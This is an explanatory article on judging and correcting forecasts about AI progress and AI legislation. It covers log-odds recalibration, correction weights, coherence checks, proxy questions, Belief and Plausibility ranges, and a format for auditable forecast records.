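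The dates of the forecasts also suggest that the bias is lasting. The Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's misses in September 2025. Two months later, LEAP's experts began giving the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro that GPT-5.2 soon overtook. If a single surprise had caused the earlier misses, people who knew about it should have adjusted. But the AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025, so the bias isn't universal. All these results come from one period of rapid progress, in which anyone who expected rapid progress would have looked skilled.

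The explanations make different predictions about forecasts that people make from now on:

| | One shared error | Lasting bias |
|---|---|---|
| New benchmark and revenue questions | Over several years, about half the outcomes exceed the median forecast | Most outcomes exceed it again |
| Forecasters who extend trends, compared with those who rely on past frequencies | Neither group stays ahead for long | Those who extend trends stay ahead |
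| Forecasters who raise all their AI estimates to make up for past misses | They are soon too high | They become more accurate |

The next large set of results will come from a survey on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One year of results can't establish how accurate the forecasts are, because the benchmark outcomes will be correlated and so count as only a few independent events. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

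## How should new estimates be adjusted when few outcomes are known?

After several years in which AI progress beat the forecasts, it is tempting to raise the next ones to compensate. Adding ten points to every forecast would turn 95% into 105%, so statisticians usually work with log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), written logit(*p*). The standard correction turns *p* into a new probability *p*′:

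$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p)$$

The number *a* corrects forecasts that are too low or too high overall, by multiplying the odds of every event by *e*ᵃ. The number *b* corrects forecasts that are too close to 50% or too far from it. Values above 1 move forecasts away from 50%, and values between 0 and 1 move them towards it. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) estimates both numbers from past forecasts by finding the pair that makes the actual outcomes most probable.

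Imagine an analyst with 30 old forecasts about AI capabilities, all at 20%. Ten of the events happened. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, and ten out of 30 means odds of 1 to 2, so the record suggests doubling the odds (*a* = ln 2, or 0.69, and *b* = 1). That would move a new forecast of 20% to 33%. But halving the log-odds (*a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5) fits the same record equally well:

| Original forecast | Odds doubled | Log-odds halved |
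|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |

The two corrections agree for a forecast of 20% but move a forecast of 80% in opposite directions. To choose between them, the analyst needs outcomes for forecasts at levels where they differ, such as 80%. The four AI achievements in the 2022 tournament don't settle the choice, because superforecasters and experts gave each of them a probability below 50%.

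The direction of the adjustment also depends on how the question is worded. If progress is faster than forecast, the analyst should raise the probability for "Will a model pass this test by 2028?" and lower it for "Will every model still fail this test in 2028?"

Recalibration can't supply knowledge that the forecaster lacked. With a positive *b*, it never changes how she ranks events from least to most likely. Guthrie and Franck give the example of someone who says 53% for the home team in every game of an ice hockey season in which home teams won 53% of the time. These forecasts are calibrated, but they can't be used to tell which games the home team is more likely to win.

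### How much of the correction to apply

If the 30 events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would still see ten or more of them happen about 6% of the time. The analyst should therefore apply only part of the correction. One simple rule multiplies *a* by a weight,

$$w = \frac{n}{n+10}$$

where *n* is the number of independent outcomes. The 10 is an assumed prior strength, which treats the original forecasts as if ten earlier outcomes had already supported them. With 30 outcomes the weight is 0.75, so the odds rise by a factor of 2^0.75, or 1.68, and 20% becomes about 30%.

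If the events depend on the pace of AI progress as strongly as those in the two-world example, the 30 outcomes carry only as much evidence as 3.8 independent ones. The weight then falls to 0.28, and an estimate of 20% becomes about 23%. With 300 such outcomes, it would become 23.5%.

The prior strength matters too:

| Assumed prior strength | 30 independent outcomes | 30 outcomes worth 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
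| 3 | 32% | 27% |
| 10 | 30% | 23% |
| 30 | 26% | 21% |

An analyst with many groups of forecasts can estimate the right strength of adjustment from how much the groups' biases differ. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, did something similar with prediction-market prices, fitting a separate *b* for each subject, time to resolution and trade size. On Kalshi, the *b* for political contracts was 0.156 above average, which Le reduced to 0.107 after allowing for noise in the estimates. The nearly five million political trades came from only about 850 events. Across the whole dataset, the margins of error were around 50 times larger when Le grouped trades by event than when he treated them as independent.

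A correction also goes out of date when forecasters change their methods. Todd says he had fixed two of his mistakes by the end of 2025, so an analyst who doubled the odds in Todd's later forecasts would be correcting for errors he no longer makes.

### From capability questions to governance questions

The invented record covers only capabilities. The analyst may also want to correct a forecast about a licensing law, for which she has no record.

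There is a reasonable case for using the same correction for both kinds of forecast. The same people often make both, and a habit such as relying too heavily on past frequencies could affect both. Governments also respond to what AI systems can do. Forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress may also expect too few incidents and too little pressure for laws.

A forecaster can underestimate how fast technology will advance but overestimate how fast legislatures will act, because legislatures have their own sources of delay. Biases can change direction even between technologies. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology.

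Le's results also count against borrowing a correction from another subject. In the last hour of trading on Kalshi, *b* was 1.34 for politics and 0.69 for weather. Ignoring *a*, a price of 70% should become 76% for a political contract and 64% for a weather contract. When Le left one subject out and tried to predict its values of *b* from the others, the predictions were poor. Even within politics, *b* ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. The general pattern of overly timid political prices did appear on both Kalshi and Polymarket, so a correction may carry over between platforms better than between subjects. (Le excluded prices below 5% and above 95%, so his results don't cover the very low probabilities common in AI forecasting.)

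The best compromise is to correct the probability of the common driver, then use the model to recalculate the probability of the law. In the two-world example, doubling the odds of fast progress raises its probability from 30% to 46%, which raises the chance of a law by the end of 2029 from 27.1% to 34.7%. Doubling the odds of the law directly would give 42.6%, but this assumes that forecasters make the same mistake about Congress as about AI models.

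Enough resolved governance forecasts would show whether new ones need correcting. If forecasters gave each event a 20% probability, it would take roughly 60 to 70 independent outcomes to favour "double the odds" over "no correction", or the reverse, by 20 to 1 on average. Questions about one country over three years can't provide that many. Questions about many legislatures over several sessions might, although legislatures copy each other, so their outcomes aren't fully independent. Until someone collects enough outcomes, any direct correction to governance forecasts should be close to zero.

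### Checks that need no outcomes

Some mistakes in estimates can be found before any outcomes are known. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, and a narrow event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. An event's conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each condition is, must also add up to its overall probability. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives a simple example of the first rule: a forecast of how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year can't fall as the year gets later.

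Here is a small set of forecasts that breaks all three rules:

| Event | Stated | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law by the end of 2028 | 24% | 24% |
| Licensing law by the end of 2029 | 20% | 27.5% |
| Licensing law by the end of 2029 that also creates a new agency | 22% | 22% |
| Major incident by the end of 2029 | 25% | 25% |
| Law by the end of 2029, given an incident | 50% | 50% |
| Law by the end of 2029, given no incident | 20% | 20% |

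The forecaster gives a law a 20% chance of passing by 2029, which is lower than the chance she gives a law by 2028 or a law with a new agency. It also conflicts with her conditional forecasts, which imply 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 20%, or 27.5%. Raising her 2029 forecast to 27.5% fixes all three problems.

A formula that used only the estimates for the two deadlines and changed them as little as possible would set both to 22%. These estimates are coherent, but they imply that no law can pass in 2029. It is better to ask the forecaster why she said 20%. Perhaps she entered it months ago, before a committee scheduled a vote, and never updated it. The repaired set may also need changing, because she may not believe what it implies. It gives only a 4.6% chance that a law passes in 2029 if none has passed before then, and an 80% chance that a law, if passed, would create an agency.

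Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using 1,587 questions answered by a system based on GPT-5.1. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and broader and narrower versions. Their own method trains a second language model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and then revise them. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score and the size of the errors in sets of probabilities that should add up to 100% (negative numbers are improvements).

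| Method | Brier score | Errors in the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Projection onto the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Recalibration with *a* and *b* | +1.7% | +28% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Neither of the two methods that removed every error in the totals was the most accurate, and one made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, it improved the Brier score by 2.7% instead of 9.3%. An incoherent set of forecasts seems most useful as a sign that the reasoning should be rechecked.

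*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) fits this interpretation. It measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a forecaster. For example, if a forecaster gives a law a 24% chance of passing by 2028 but a 20% chance by 2029, a trader could sell a $1 bet on the earlier date for $0.24 and buy one on the later date for $0.20. Whenever the first bet pays out, so does the second, so the trader keeps at least $0.04. Language models whose forecasts allowed less of this profit also tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks on conditional forecasts the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the inconsistencies, its accuracy didn't improve.

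Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives a 0% chance to every incident, law and agreement, alone or in combination, passes every coherence check. The independent and two-world versions of the three-event example also pass, although the chance that all three events happen is 2.0% in one and 6.6% in the other.

Recalibrating estimates can also make them inconsistent again. In the two-world example, doubling the odds of an incident and of a law raises the probability of each from 27.1% to 42.6%. Doubling the odds in the conditional forecasts as well gives a 61% chance of a law after an incident and a 34% chance without one. Together with the new probability of an incident, these forecasts imply a 45.8% chance of a law, not 42.6%. An analyst should recalibrate as few numbers as possible, calculate the rest from them, and then repeat the consistency checks.

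### Short-dated proxy questions

A proxy question resolves soon, and its answer is evidence about a distant event. Karger and colleagues proposed tournaments that use such questions to hold forecasters accountable for short-range accuracy and help settle long-range disputes.

A good proxy has an uncertain answer that depends strongly on whether the distant event is coming. Take a binding international agreement on AI by 2050, with an invented probability of 30%, and two possible proxies for 2028:

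| Proxy by the end of 2028 | Chance if the agreement is coming | Chance if it is not | Agreement, after "yes" | Agreement, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several governments open treaty negotiations | 40% | 10% | 63% | 22% |
| A summit statement mentions AI risk | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

The second proxy will almost certainly resolve "yes", which would barely change the forecast. The first proxy is more useful, but only if the 40% and 10% figures are about right, and nobody can check them against past AI treaties.

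Selection can make a weak proxy look strong. An organiser who tests 20 unrelated indicators against past events, with a 5% false-positive rate, will on average find one that passes by chance. Organisers also prefer questions with public data and quick answers, so they tend to choose benchmarks over the competence of a regulator or the willingness of two governments to negotiate.

When proxies share a driver, a forecaster can make a different error by counting the same evidence more than once. Imagine three proxies that behave like the events in the two-world example. The first "yes" raises the chance of a licensing law from 27% to 44%, which slightly more than doubles its odds. A forecaster who raised the odds by the same factor for each of the other two would reach 78%. The correct figure is 59%, because the chance that progress is fast is already 90% after two "yes" results, so the third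 adds little. The chance of a law in this model never exceeds 60%, however many proxies resolve "yes".

Success on proxies would be more reassuring if people who forecast accurately over short periods also did so over long ones, but there is very little evidence on whether they do. The near-zero correlation in the 2022 tournament was between short-range accuracy and opinions about long-range risks, so it doesn't show whether the better short-range forecasters will also be more accurate in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant on short-range questions. Once the questions resolving in 2030 are scored, forecasters' short-range accuracy can be compared directly with their accuracy over about eight years.

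Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

### Ranges, Belief and Plausibility

With so little evidence, some analysts doubt that forecasters should give a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. The known star supports one-in-six confidence that a star will come up, which Lohn calls Belief. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is four in six. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based only on the visible sides.

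Lohn suggests that experts divide their confidence into three parts: the evidence in favour, the evidence against, and what they don't know. An expert on the licensing law might answer 2%, 18% and 80%. Belief in the law is then 2%, and Plausibility, which is everything except the evidence against, is 82%. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two, which gives 10%. Another expert could answer 10%, 90% and 0% and reach the same probability. Reporting only the 10% would hide the fact that the first expert has hardly any evidence, while the second claims to know everything relevant.

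Lohn acknowledges weaknesses in the method. Two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe can have a combined Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on whether the rest of their confidence is treated as ignorance or as evidence against a catastrophe, and on the rule used to combine their views. People also have more practice estimating probabilities than Beliefs. He therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to add two questions about the strength of the evidence for and against.

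Making a decision still requires a probability. Suppose a company can spend $4 million now to avoid a $50 million loss if the law passes. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a law is above 8%. The company would wait if it used the Belief of 2% as the probability, but prepare if it used the Plausibility of 82%. To choose, it has to decide how much of the unknown 80% to count towards a law, which amounts to choosing a probability.

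A range around the estimate is still useful. If the company's range is 5% to 15%, whether it should prepare depends on the true probability, so more research may be worth paying for. If the range is 12% to 20%, the company should prepare wherever the true probability falls within it.

Sarma and colleagues propose using forecasts to build scenarios instead of optimising around one number. They note that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They also recommend naming in advance the observations that would require a rethink, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Scenario planning works well when preparation costs little or is useful in many scenarios. When a budget covers only two of five scenarios, though, whoever picks the two is giving weights to all five, and others can challenge those weights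 more easily if they are written down.

### What to write down

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for tracing how an AI system reached its forecast. The system starts with a base probability from a named model and lists the inputs and assumptions. It then adds factors that the model left out, each with a number that multiplies the odds. Before adding a factor, the system checks that the base probability doesn't already include that factor and that the factor doesn't share a cause with another one.

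For the licensing law, a forecaster might start from 10% for 2027, or odds of 1 to 9. A committee schedules a vote, which she thinks doubles the odds, and a party leader endorses the bill, which she thinks multiplies them by 1.5. Applying both adjustments gives 25%. If the committee scheduled the vote only because of the endorsement, applying both counts much of the same news twice. Adjusting only for the scheduled vote gives 18%.

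With GPT-5.4, the format lowered the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on Polymarket questions and from 0.103 to 0.087 on Kalshi questions. Many of those questions concerned share prices, cryptocurrencies and sport, for which good statistical models exist. No comparable model exists for AI laws, so the accuracy gain may not carry over to them. An explicit calculation still helps readers find mistakes afterwards.

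A record for the licensing law could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and date | Full resolution criteria, as worded on 4 January 2027 |
| Base probability | 10% for 2027, with the reference class and start date behind it |
| Adjustments | Committee vote: odds × 2. Endorsement: left out, same cause |
| Original forecast | 18% |
| Correction | None, because no governance record exists |
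| Conditional forecasts | 30% if a major incident happens by June, 17% if not |
| Common drivers | Pace of AI progress; control of Congress |
| Next review | After the committee votes, or on 1 July |

The conditional forecasts pass the coherence check if she gives an incident by June about an 8% chance, so she should record that figure too. She should also keep every earlier version of the forecast, including those from weeks when nothing happened, because recording only the last update before resolution would make her look more accurate than she was.

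When a correction applies, the record needs to include the original forecast as well as the corrected one. If a forecaster corrects 20% to 30%, records only the 30%, and such events then happen 30% of the time, a later analyst would conclude that her judgement needs no correction and go back to publishing 20% for similar events.
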